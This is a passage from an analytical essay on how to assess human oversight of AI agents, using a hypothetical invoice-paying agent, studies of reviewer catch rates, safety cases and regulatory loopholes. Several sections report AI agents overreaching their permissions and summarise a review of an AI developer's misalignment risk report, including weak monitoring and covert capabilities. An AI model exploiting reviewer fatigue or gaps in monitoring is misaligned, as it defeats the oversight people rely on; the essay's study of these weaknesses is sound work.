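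The 45.5 per cent is a share of the mistakes that remained, not a miss rate. It would rise if the AI helped clinicians avoid more of their other mistakes, even if they became no worse at catching the AI's. The share of the AI's errors that clinicians overcame is more useful, and it can be calculated from the study's breakdown of results. The AI was wrong in 9.1 per cent of all diagnoses, and in 6.1 per cent of all diagnoses it was wrong but the clinicians still gave the right answer, so they overcame about two thirds of its errors. Without the AI, they got about 77 per cent of the same cases right. Patients would have gained overall from the AI, even though clinicians did worse on the cases it got wrong.

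Wang and colleagues had warned the clinicians about unreliable diagnoses and displayed the AI's confidence beside each one. All 20 of the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, but not enough to make testing unnecessary. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures may not apply to a real product.

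### How often users approve what agents ask

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. The high approval rate may mean that nearly all the commands are safe, or that users approve them without reading. The rejected plans show that users of the same tool do sometimes object, though a plan also contains more to disagree with than a command.

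*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether users refuse requests that they ought to refuse. Participants using ordinary permission prompts approved 96 of 238 actions in which the agent overreached, or 40 per cent. Participants who had first written their own permission policy approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that still reached them. Their policies had already determined which actions they would see, so the higher rate doesn't prove that writing a policy made them careless.

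The experiment in which human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands was a seeded-error test. Anthropic had a vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was comparing people with its own automatic checker, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so the overall figure may be too low for users at work. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, so a test confined to the first half hour of a shift would probably overstate the reviewer's performance.

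Some approvals in a log are given automatically, not by a person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files.

### Where to set the catch rate

A reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted error, so planted errors alone are a poor test. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of planted errors but also objected to 10 per cent of correct outputs. A reviewer at the invoice company who objected to correct payments at the same rate would hold about 40 of them a day. The experts in the study also rarely changed their ratings after disagreeing with the AI, which is another reason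 to count the payments a reviewer stops rather than the doubts they express.

| Study | Reviewers | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | Dangerous commands | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Silent defects in code | 39% |
| *EduPanel* | Experts | Planted errors in ratings of teaching videos | 44% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Participants using ordinary prompts | Overreaching actions | 60% |
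| Wang and colleagues | 40 clinicians | Wrong AI diagnoses | About 67% |

The tasks are too different for a fair ranking, but none of these groups came near 95 per cent. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that a regulator who demands a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect "mandating a breach of duty". This is a good objection to a limit on the reviewer alone, but a weaker one to a limit on the whole arrangement, because the company can add automatic checks, slow the agent down or lower the amount it may pay. If the arrangement still fails, people probably can't oversee that agent well enough for it to run.

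A company can derive the limit from the losses it is willing to bear:

highest acceptable miss rate = acceptable yearly loss ÷ (wrong payments a year × average loss)

Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's 100,000 yearly payments is wrong and the average loss is €500. Without review, the company would lose €50,000 a year. If it is willing to lose €10,000, the reviewer can miss up to 20 per cent of wrong payments. If nobody at the company would defend losing more than €25,000, a miss rate above 50 per cent is plainly unacceptable. The 20 per cent limit belongs in guidance on what "effective" means, and the 50 per cent limit in the disqualifying condition. An average loss is a poor basis for setting limits when one wrong payment could ruin the company, so very large payments need their own limit.

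The finished clause might read:

> In the 90 days before the assessment, the assessor plants 20 wrong payments among the invoice agent's payments, on different days and at different hours. Oversight of the agent is unacceptable if the company stops five or fewer of them before they become final. Stopping six or more counts in the company's favour only if reviewers hold no more than 5 per cent of correct payments in the same period. Oversight is also unacceptable if the company prevents the test.

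### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues propose empirical tests that are more ambitious than a test using 20 false invoices. Overseers would monitor an AI system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers detected wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and correctly overrode the system. A controlled experiment could also compare oversight designs, such as two ways of explaining the system's output.

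They expect such studies to need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and they expect that it will often take several studies to get reliable results. A small business may have no such staff. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test, for example after each update of the AI or each change of personnel.

For the invoice agent, checking twenty planted errors at three minutes each takes the reviewer one hour, and preparing them takes someone perhaps two days. The test is this quick because everyone can agree that a duplicate payment is wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so in recruitment an assessor may be unable to say which rejections are errors. The assessor could still plant clear errors, such as a candidate rejected for lacking a degree that appears on the CV, but would learn little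 about how well the reviewer spots subtler unfairness.

Some checklist items are nearly worthless as evidence. Two of the paper's sample items are that the overseer has had adequate training and has been told about over-trusting AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, ChatGPT's advice contained deliberate errors. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although all its members would have passed both checklist items.

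This is also a reason to doubt the suggested combination, in which an empirical test follows only if the checklist gives an unclear result. The invoice reviewer with 54 seconds per payment could clearly pass the checklist by having a certificate and a stop button, and would then never be tested. It would be better to reject arrangements with the quick checks first and then test those that remain. At the bank with 200 agents, an assessor could compare payment volumes with duty hours, then plant errors only where the reviewers have enough time to find them. The drafter can settle how often to test by requiring a new test whenever the agent gets a new model, the volume rises by a stated percentage or a reviewer leaves.

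### Figures that mislead

Many companies already record how often reviewers override their systems, but that rate can't replace planting errors because it doesn't show how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose two companies each make 400 payments a day, and their reviewers never hold a correct one. At the first company, 10 payments are wrong and reviewers hold all of them. At the second, 40 are wrong and reviewers hold 10. Both companies record an override rate of 2.5%, although the second company's reviewers missed 30 wrong payments.

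| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments a day | 4 | 36 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 10% |
| Payments held a day | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong payments that become final a day | 0.4 | 32.4 |

The override rates are identical, although one company loses 81 times as many payments as the other. If 20 errors were seeded, the careful reviewer would catch about 18 and the inattentive one about two. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

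Time per item can show that a review was inadequate, but not that it was adequate. A reviewer who approves 400 payments in ten minutes spends an average of 1.5 seconds on each and cannot have read them. But a reviewer who takes three minutes per payment may just have left each one open while doing something else. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they dealt with and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though some of the extra time may have gone into repairs.

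Software that measures typing or mouse movement would be worse. In the same study, participants who fixed a silent defect were not typing for about 62 per cent of their time, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed one. Some were presumably reading or thinking, which a manager who rewarded constant activity would have discouraged.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The time saved helps if reviewers use it to check more payments.

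Errors that surface after review are better evidence because they are real. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discover each defect during review, afterwards, or only once the work is in use. But a count of defects found after review leaves out those nobody has discovered, such as a duplicate payment that the supplier may keep quiet about. The count can also rise because the agent is making more mistakes, even if the reviewer is as careful as before.

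An assessor can still use several of these figures to decide when to test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that do not grow as the agent's work becomes more complex. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to rate employees, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. They propose responding to a missed canary with a break, a rotation or retraining. A company can reduce the other risks by reporting results by shift rather than by person, if several people work each shift. Reporting a single figure for the whole company would protect reviewers better, but the company could then miss a night shift that catches almost nothing.

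## Judging oversight that shows none of the listed failures

Suppose the invoice company stops six of the 20 planted payments. Its rota has no gaps, its reviewers have enough time, the approval screen shows both account numbers, and nobody has restarted the agent early. The company has avoided every disqualifying condition on the list. But if it stops the same share of real wrong payments, 30 per cent, it loses €35,000 a year, more than anyone there would defend.

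An assessor who finds none of the listed failures could record "acceptable", which would treat their absence as proof that the oversight is adequate. Recording "not shown unacceptable" instead would mean only that the assessor looked for certain failures and did not find them. The assessor could also require the company to argue that its oversight works. Engineers in dangerous industries have long disagreed about whether such a requirement does any good.

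### Safety cases

The argument those engineers write is called a safety case, and Manheim and Homewood want companies to make a similar one for human supervision. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the idea to disasters such as the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. A regulator that requires a safety case lets the company choose how to make its plant safe but expects an explanation of why those choices work.

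Most safety cases go through the hazards one by one. In an example from Hawkins, the top claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The writer first has to define these terms. The user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from each hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The pump's hazard log has three entries: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. The writer therefore splits the top claim into three, one for each hazard, and keeps splitting those until evidence can support each claim directly.

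For the invoice agent, the three hazards found earlier would lead to these claims:

- The company stops or recalls wrong payments before they become final.
- The agent does not go on paying from false data.
- The reviewer's checks do not make correct payments overdue.
- No other hazard matters.

The last claim is easy to forget because it is not about any particular hazard. It is needed because the other three could all be true of an agent that also emails suppliers' bank details to strangers.

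The company can avoid a disqualifying condition on the list just by showing that a reviewer was on duty. In a safety case, it also has to explain why that reviewer would notice a wrong payment.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe. In her slides on certification, she argues that people can always find an argument and some evidence that a system is safe, whether or not it is. If their goal is to prove safety, they focus on evidence for it and interpret what they find as supporting it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Her solution is to stop certifying systems on the basis of an argument for safety.

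A finance manager who had to show that oversight of the invoice agent was effective might collect training certificates and examples of payments the reviewer had rightly held. The manager would be less likely to look for duplicate payments that suppliers had kept without reporting them. The British employers who thought their hiring managers were making the decisions may have judged themselves similarly.

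Writing the argument late makes the bias worse. In *Nancy's White Papers*, Leveson says her July 2020 paper on the limitations of safety assurance discusses the effort people put into showing that a system is safe after designing it, and some alternatives. Hawkins agrees that late safety cases are a problem, because they cannot influence the design and their writers are under more pressure to conclude that the system is safe.

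Both sides cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Leveson says in her slides that the accident investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Hawkins quotes the investigator, Charles Haddon-Cave, who called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the safety case with proper skill, care and attention. This suggests that the fault was in one bad safety case. It does not fully answer Leveson, because if she is right about confirmation bias, many other safety cases will be bad too.

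### What the defenders reply

In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson reviews Leveson's 2011 paper from the offshore oil industry's point of view. He objects that she gives no source for her statement that accident rates were much higher in some industries that had adopted safety cases, and that published data from the North Sea do not support it. He accepts that confirmation bias is important, and his answer to it is a regulator with enough skill and status to challenge the company's argument rigorously.

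Wilkinson adds that fixed rules have the same weakness, because a regulator who issues them is in a sense telling companies that following them will make them safe. An assessor who rates oversight "acceptable" because it has none of the disqualifying conditions on a list makes the same promise, without even giving an argument that someone could challenge.

He also questions Leveson's comparison with American nuclear submarines. He argues that fixed rules can work for submarines because one organisation runs a fleet with only a few classes of boat, while oil platforms differ in design, equipment and ownership. The bank with 200 similar invoice agents is in roughly the navy's position, and a company with the first agent of its kind is closer to the oil industry's.

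Wilkinson helped develop the British system of offshore safety cases and design the Australian regulator, so he is partly defending his own work. His best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group. It found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, sometimes because a company had never examined its operations so systematically. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits, and confirmation bias could affect those perceptions too.

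Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, consider confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases but reject the claim that companies write them only at the end of development. They find little good evidence on whether safety cases work. The main review of the subject relied on earlier literature and interviews, and accounts of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". They stress that this does not show safety cases are ineffective, since hardly anyone has measured the value of other safety work either. They think it is more useful to ask whether a safety case does more good than the alternatives.

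Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would ever approve a direct comparison, because it would mean paying for expensive safety work twice. AI agents make the comparison much cheaper. The bank could randomly choose 100 of its 200 invoice agents and have their teams write safety cases, while the other 100 teams spend the same number of hours rechecking reviewers' decisions. An assessor would then plant errors among all the agents' payments and compare how many each group stopped.

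Hawkins's 2025 paper proposes a way of writing safety cases that requires the writers to look for doubts as they go. They draft one level of the argument, look for challenges to it, and deal with them before drafting the next level. Independent reviewers examine the result, and the company reconsiders it when the system or its operation changes.

Hawkins also separates the risk argument, which covers only how hazards arise and what controls them, from confidence arguments about matters such as staff competence. For the invoice company, the claim that "a reviewer can recall any payment within the hour" would belong in the risk argument, and a training certificate would belong in a confidence argument. Keeping the two separate would make it obvious if the company had many certificates but no account of how it recalls payments.

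These proposals are sensible, but Hawkins illustrates them with the insulin pump, and an illustration cannot show that they reduce bias. Until the independent review, the people looking for challenges to the argument also want it to succeed.

### Removing reasons for doubt

Another response to confirmation bias is to start with reasons to doubt a claim. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, adapts an idea that Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 for establishing scientific theories. In their method, now known as eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons to doubt it and then remove them. A successful test increases confidence only if it removes a particular doubt.

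They call a reason for doubt a defeater. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, which someone could attack in three ways:

- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim. Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Tweety is really a bat.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but questions whether the claim follows from it. Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to do so.

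Suppose the invoice company has improved its oversight and now claims to stop at least 80 per cent of wrong payments before they become final. As evidence, it cites its latest test, in which it stopped all 20 planted payments. If it stopped only 80 per cent of wrong payments, it would get a perfect score about 1 per cent of the time. The table gives five reasons to doubt the claim.

| Reason for doubt | Kind | What the company found | Removed? |
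|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' account statements show that many duplicate payments became final. | Rebutting | The statements for the last 90 days show one. | Yes |
| The agent has had a new model since the test. | Undermining | The change log shows no new model. | Yes |
| The reviewers knew when the test would take place. | Undercutting | Only the assessor had the schedule. | Yes |
| The planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. | Undercutting | Nothing yet. | No |
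| The agent makes a kind of wrong payment that nobody planted. | Undercutting | Nothing yet. | No |

Goodenough and colleagues would write the company's confidence as 3|5, read as "three out of five". This is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true. They are mainly interested in the remaining doubts, because the company can decide whether to work on them. For example, it could address the fourth doubt by planting copies of wrong payments that the agent made last year.

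The notation gives a company that wants a perfect score a reason not to look hard for doubts. A company that thought of only two doubts and removed both would score 2|2, which counts as total confidence. If a critic then raised a third doubt, confidence would fall to 2|3, although the oversight had not changed.

Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise more doubts, and that in practice people stop when further doubts no longer seem credible. Their main example is users' mistakes on a medical device's keypad. After listing three design errors that could cause such mistakes, they add the doubt that "not all design errors relevant to keypad use have been identified". This doubt is about the list itself, like the last row of the table for the invoice agent.

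### When refuting every doubt proves the claim

Let A stand for "the oversight is adequate", and D1 to Dn for the failures on a list. Each listed failure is enough to make oversight inadequate:

(D1 or D2 or … or Dn) → not A

A clean list shows that every D is false. It is tempting to conclude that A is true, but that would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. If it has rained, the street is wet, but the street may also be wet on a dry day because someone has washed it. To conclude that the oversight is adequate, the assessor also needs the reverse:

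not A → (D1 or D2 or … or Dn)

Oversight that shows none of the listed failures can be judged adequate only if the list covers every way in which oversight could be inadequate. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, state this condition in terms of a system with several parts. The statement "if every part is sound, the system is safe" does not imply that the system is unsafe when a part is faulty, unless the statement holds "if and only if".

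A list can easily turn out to be incomplete. In one of their examples, an electrician argues that a new light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. A critic replies that any of them could be fine now and fail soon. The electrician had included every component but overlooked future failures. The clause on the invoice agent's approval screen has a similar gap, because the assessor tests the screen only on the day of the assessment.

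They also consider a system that is safe as long as either of two subsystems works. A sound argument for its safety has to cover the case where both are working, as well as the cases where only one is, because the two might interfere with each other. Similarly, a company with two reviewers may find that each is careful alone but leaves the checking to the other when both are on duty.

Bloomfield and colleagues give every claim in an argument one of three values: true, false or unsupported. Under their rules, a claim that could be true for any of several reasons is true if at least one of those reasons is true, and unsupported otherwise. Suppose any of ten listed failures would make "the oversight is inadequate" true, and the company refutes all ten. That claim is then unsupported rather than false, so "the oversight is adequate" is also unsupported, which closely matches "not shown unacceptable".

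They also point out that the effect of finding a claim unsupported depends on how the main claim is worded. If the main claim is "the system is safe", someone has to do more work before anyone can decide whether it is true. If it is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", an unsupported claim has the same practical result as a false one. A drafter who writes "the company must show that its oversight is effective" therefore puts the burden of proof on the company, and showing none of the listed failures is not enough to comply.

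Complete lists are possible for some narrow claims. If money can leave the payment system by only one route, an engineer may be able to check every way a payment could leave without approval. But engineers can't know that they have identified all the hazards of a whole system, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) acknowledge in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*.

Bloomfield and colleagues define doubt as one minus confidence, and estimate the doubt in a claim by adding the doubts in everything it depends on. Suppose the invoice company is 98 per cent confident that it controls each of its three hazards, and 90 per cent confident that no other hazard matters. Its total doubt is 2 + 2 + 2 + 10 = 16 per cent. Even perfect evidence on the three hazards would reduce this only to 10 per cent, so the company should look next for a fourth hazard. Bloomfield and colleagues intend such figures to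 direct effort, not to decide whether a system is safe enough.

### How much a clean list is worth

A clean list can still be good evidence without being proof. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure that they mention, which comes from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)]

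A result of zero means that the evidence does not help to decide between the two.

Suppose 95 per cent of adequate oversight arrangements would show none of the listed failures, but only 30 per cent of inadequate ones would. An adequate arrangement is then about 3.2 times as likely as an inadequate one to have a clean list. An assessor who initially gave an arrangement a 50 per cent chance of being adequate should raise this to 76 per cent after seeing a clean list. If 90 per cent of inadequate arrangements would also have a clean list, the ratio is only 1.06, and the chance rises to 51 per cent.

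The value of finding none of the listed failures depends heavily on how often bad oversight would also pass. The drafter can estimate this by applying the list to past arrangements that later proved bad. If nearly all of them would have passed, passing is almost no evidence that oversight is good.

### Why some prefer a positive argument

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather argue that a system is safe than argue that it is "not unsafe", because a list of doubts is rarely complete. The two claims are equivalent in ordinary logic, but Bloomfield and Rushby think a safety case should give the underlying reasons why a system is safe, and a series of refuted objections may not include any.

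Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by the safety researcher Michael Holloway, in which a teenager called Jon asks his father to let his friend Tim drive him to a game. The argument that Tim is a safe driver has four parts: he meets the legal requirements, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important points and whether they are enough. They would want data on how safely young men drive and on what increases the risk. The father has a list of possible problems, almost none of which apply to Tim, but he has no account of what makes a young driver safe.

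A positive argument for the invoice agent might be that reviewers stop wrong payments because they have three minutes to check each one, can see both account numbers, and can recall a payment within the hour. The evidence would be the test in which reviewers with that much time caught 17 of 20 errors. If the number of payments later rises by half, anyone who reads the argument can see that the claim about three minutes is no longer true. This would be much harder to see from a list of refuted objections.

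Bloomfield and Rushby record the doubts, or "defeaters", inside the positive argument. If a doubt turns out to be true, the writers must change the argument, and perhaps the system. If it turns out to be false, it stays in the file as a comment, so that the next person with the same doubt can read the answer. If the writers can't settle a doubt, they may accept it as a remaining risk, but they must do so deliberately and explain why its likelihood and consequences are tolerable.

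They present this as an informal preference. They accept that arguing against a claim helps counter confirmation bias, and that other engineers report using eliminative argumentation successfully on real systems. A positive argument can also be incomplete, since most safety cases include a step that goes through a list of hazards. The main advantage of a positive argument is that it explains why the oversight works, which seems worth the extra writing for an agent that handles a lot of money.

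Engineers disagree about whether assessors should see the recorded doubts. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague's view that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", but also note that an assessor may want to know which objections the developers considered. Their software can therefore show or hide the doubts. An assessor of the invoice agent could write down their own doubts before reading the company's. Any doubts the company had missed would indicate how carefully it had looked.

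### A conclusion that was better than its argument

A recent review of an AI company's risk report shows why an assessor should judge the conclusion and the argument separately. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. This part makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", appears to be a completeness claim, like the invoice company's claim that no other hazard matters.

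Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was correct, and that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

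The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The reassuring results might have looked much the same if the risk had been high, so by Good's measure they were only weak evidence that it was low. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

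The reason a conclusion is correct determines how long it will stay correct. If the risk is low because the models cannot do much harm, the next model may change that. Similarly, the invoice company might lose little money because its agent rarely makes mistakes, even though its reviewer catches almost none of them. An assessor who recorded only "acceptable" would not warn the company that the reviewer would miss most of a worse agent's mistakes too.

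Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal version of the risk report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto weakens any outside review, because readers can't know whether the company would have allowed a harsher one to be published.

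METR had access to much more private data for a November review of another part of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A specific warning condition may have been present even though the general conclusion was correct, as one would expect of a threshold that gives early warning. This is the reverse of a case where oversight shows none of the listed failures but is still inadequate.

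It may be unfair to hold an invoice company and an AI developer to the same standard. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. The invoice company has a workable method, planting errors, so an assessor can reasonably demand a stronger argument from it than anyone can yet give about the risks of the most advanced models.

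### What the assessor should record

Oversight that shows none of the listed failures should be judged "acceptable" only if somebody has shown that the list is complete, which is rarely possible for oversight as a whole. "Not shown unacceptable" is accurate, but if the assessment stops there, the company at the start of this section can go on losing €35,000 a year. Requiring the company to argue that its oversight is adequate would address this problem, but it takes time and invites confirmation bias.

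How much more the company has to do should depend on what the agent can do. For an agent that books meeting rooms, a written argument would probably cost more than any mistake it could prevent, so the assessor can stop at "not shown unacceptable". The invoice agent's mistakes would cost €50,000 a year without review, which justifies a few days of work. If an agent could do serious, irreversible harm, it should not run until outside reviewers have tried and failed to refute its overseers' argument.

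For the invoice agent, the requirement might read:

An assessor who finds none of the listed failures records "not shown unacceptable", with the date, the version of the list and the agent's model. Within 30 days, the company must state what share of wrong payments its oversight stops, explain why it stops that share, and list the reasons for doubt that the company has considered. A person who does not report to the manager responsible for the agent must then look for further reasons for doubt. Until the company has removed each doubt, or the assessor has accepted it in writing, the agent may pay no more than €10,000 a day.

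The payment limit gives the company a reason to finish the argument. The outside critic serves as a small-scale version of Wilkinson's regulator. The clause sets no minimum number of doubts, because a critic who had to find five would probably invent some.

The assessor should end with a written decision. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a "sentencing statement", in which the assessors describe their understanding of the system, assessment of the argument and decision on whether the system may operate. For the invoice agent, the statement should also list the changes that would require a new decision, which can be the same ones that require a new test.

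Under this clause, the company that stopped six of the 20 planted payments would have to state the share of wrong payments it stops. If it gave its test result of 30 per cent, the assessor could reject the arrangement under the general standard. If it claimed 80 per cent, its own test would be a rebutting defeater, because a company that stopped 80 per cent of wrong payments would stop six or fewer out of 20 in only about two of every million tests.

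## Loopholes in each form and how to close them

A company whose oversight fails an assessment can improve that oversight or look for a way to satisfy the wording of the requirement without improving anything. *Rule Porousness and the Design of Legal Directives*, a 2008 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the term "avoision" for conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without breaking the rule. Under a list of failures, the company can alter its oversight until no item on the list describes it, while under a standard of adequacy it can reinterpret the wording and leave its oversight unchanged.

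### Loopholes in a list

The simplest loophole is a failure nobody listed. Suppose the invoice company starts buying parts from Hungarian suppliers, and its reviewers don't read Hungarian. They are on duty, have three minutes for each payment, see both account numbers and can stop the agent, but they can't tell whether an invoice matches the order. No named clause covers this. The residual clause may not either, because it applies only if nobody could have "seen" the details needed to recognise a mistake, and the reviewers did see them.

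A limit on amounts gives people a reason to stay just under it. Payments above €5,000 need a reviewer's approval, so a purchasing department that finds approval slow might ask suppliers to keep their invoices to €4,990. An assessor can look for this in the payment log. Suppose the agent made 15 payments between €4,500 and €5,000 in the month before the rule and 27 in the month after, while payments between €5,000 and €5,500 fell from 14 to 2. The company has probably moved 12 payments under the limit.

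Splitting works on larger sums. The clause on duty hours exempts payments of €20 or less and sets no limit on their total, so the agent could pay a €9,000 invoice at midnight in 450 parts of €20, with nobody on duty. Limiting the total of exempt payments to €200 a night would prevent this. The €5,000 limit could apply to the total the agent pays one supplier in 30 days. This would also affect innocent cases, such as a supplier who delivers €1,500 of goods every week and passes the limit with the fourth delivery. Adding up only the parts of one invoice would spare that supplier, but the company could then ask for several invoices. The wider clause seems better here, because an extra approval takes only three minutes.

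A company can also rename an action to avoid a clause. If the clause covers payments "that the invoice agent starts", the company could have the agent write a list of "recommendations", have an ordinary script make the payments, and then argue that the script started them. Similarly, American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties for breach of contract, and *Rule Porousness and the Design of Legal Directives* explains that experienced parties disguise the penalty as an option to buy, the price of a future purchase or a bonus. Some courts look past the label. A drafter can guard against relabeling by defining the action by its effect, for example as "any money that leaves the account because of the agent's output, unless a person decided on that payment".

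The note argues that a rule with loopholes can still work well if the people who use them are the ones it didn't need to cover. The ban on penalties protects inexperienced parties, so it may not matter that experienced ones can escape it. This argument is unlikely to help with oversight, because the companies best able to rename their payments are those with good lawyers, and there is no reason to think their agents need less watching.

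Finally, a company can treat the minimum as the target, as Morse's lobbyists would with their $10 lunches. A company fails the planted-error test if it stops five or fewer of the 20 errors. One that stops 80 per cent of wrong payments could cut its reviewers' hours until it stopped only 45 per cent and still pass about 94 times in 100. Its expected losses would rise from €10,000 a year to €27,500, but its savings in wages might exceed the increase. The drafter can make this harder by requiring an explanation whenever a company stops at least six fewer errors than in an earlier test. A drop that large would rarely happen by chance if the reviewers were as good as before.

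### Loopholes in a standard

Because an adequacy standard sets no exact limit, somebody has to interpret it, and the company usually does so first. A finance manager asked whether oversight is "effective" might answer that reviewers stop 80 per cent of the wrong payments they examine, without counting the payments they never open. The manager may sincerely think this is the right figure. To limit self-serving interpretation, the company should have to say how it will measure effectiveness before it has any results.

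The assessor's own method may help too. Backof, Bamber and Carpenter (2016), in *Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting?*, tested ways of structuring the judgement of senior auditors at the four largest accounting firms and found that a framework helped if it made them weigh the pros and cons of alternative accounting methods. An assessor could likewise write down two or three possible interpretations of "effective", and the case for each, before reading the company's.

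A standard that doesn't specify evidence also lets the company choose it, and documents are the easiest kind to produce. The drafter can add that a policy, training certificate or job description counts as evidence of effective oversight only if it comes with a record of what the reviewers stopped.

Inadequate oversight may be hard to prove even when an assessor suspects it, which makes companies less likely to comply. Suppose a second reviewer would cost a company €40,000 a year, and a finding of inadequate oversight would cost it €100,000. A company that considers only money will hire the reviewer if the chance of such a finding is above 40 per cent. If assessors can prove inadequacy in only one case out of four, doing nothing costs €25,000 on average, and the company saves money by not complying. If the requirement instead lists a specific failure that is easy to prove, and this raises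 the chance of a finding to 90 per cent, doing nothing costs €90,000 on average. A drafter who has to keep a standard of adequacy can get some of the same effect by making the company prove that its oversight is adequate.

The meaning of a standard can also slip over time. Suppose reviewers spend three minutes on each payment in the first year, and the company cuts that time by a tenth every year. An assessor who compares each year only with the last will see a small change, but after five years the reviewers have 106 seconds per payment. Raskolnikov expects pressure from clients to loosen lawyers' shared reading of a vague test in a similar way. The assessor should therefore compare each arrangement with the first one that passed, as well as with last year's.

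### Which form organisations avoid more

Much of the evidence on avoidance comes from accounting for leases. An airline that leases an aircraft for most of its working life is in much the same position as one that borrowed money to buy it. Accounting standards therefore used to require companies to record such a lease, called a capital lease, as an asset and a debt. Companies often preferred to call it an operating lease, which kept the debt off the balance sheet. Under the American standard, a lease counted as debt if it lasted at least 75 per cent of the asset's useful life. The international standard used the words "the major part" instead, so researchers could compare a fixed threshold with a general phrase.

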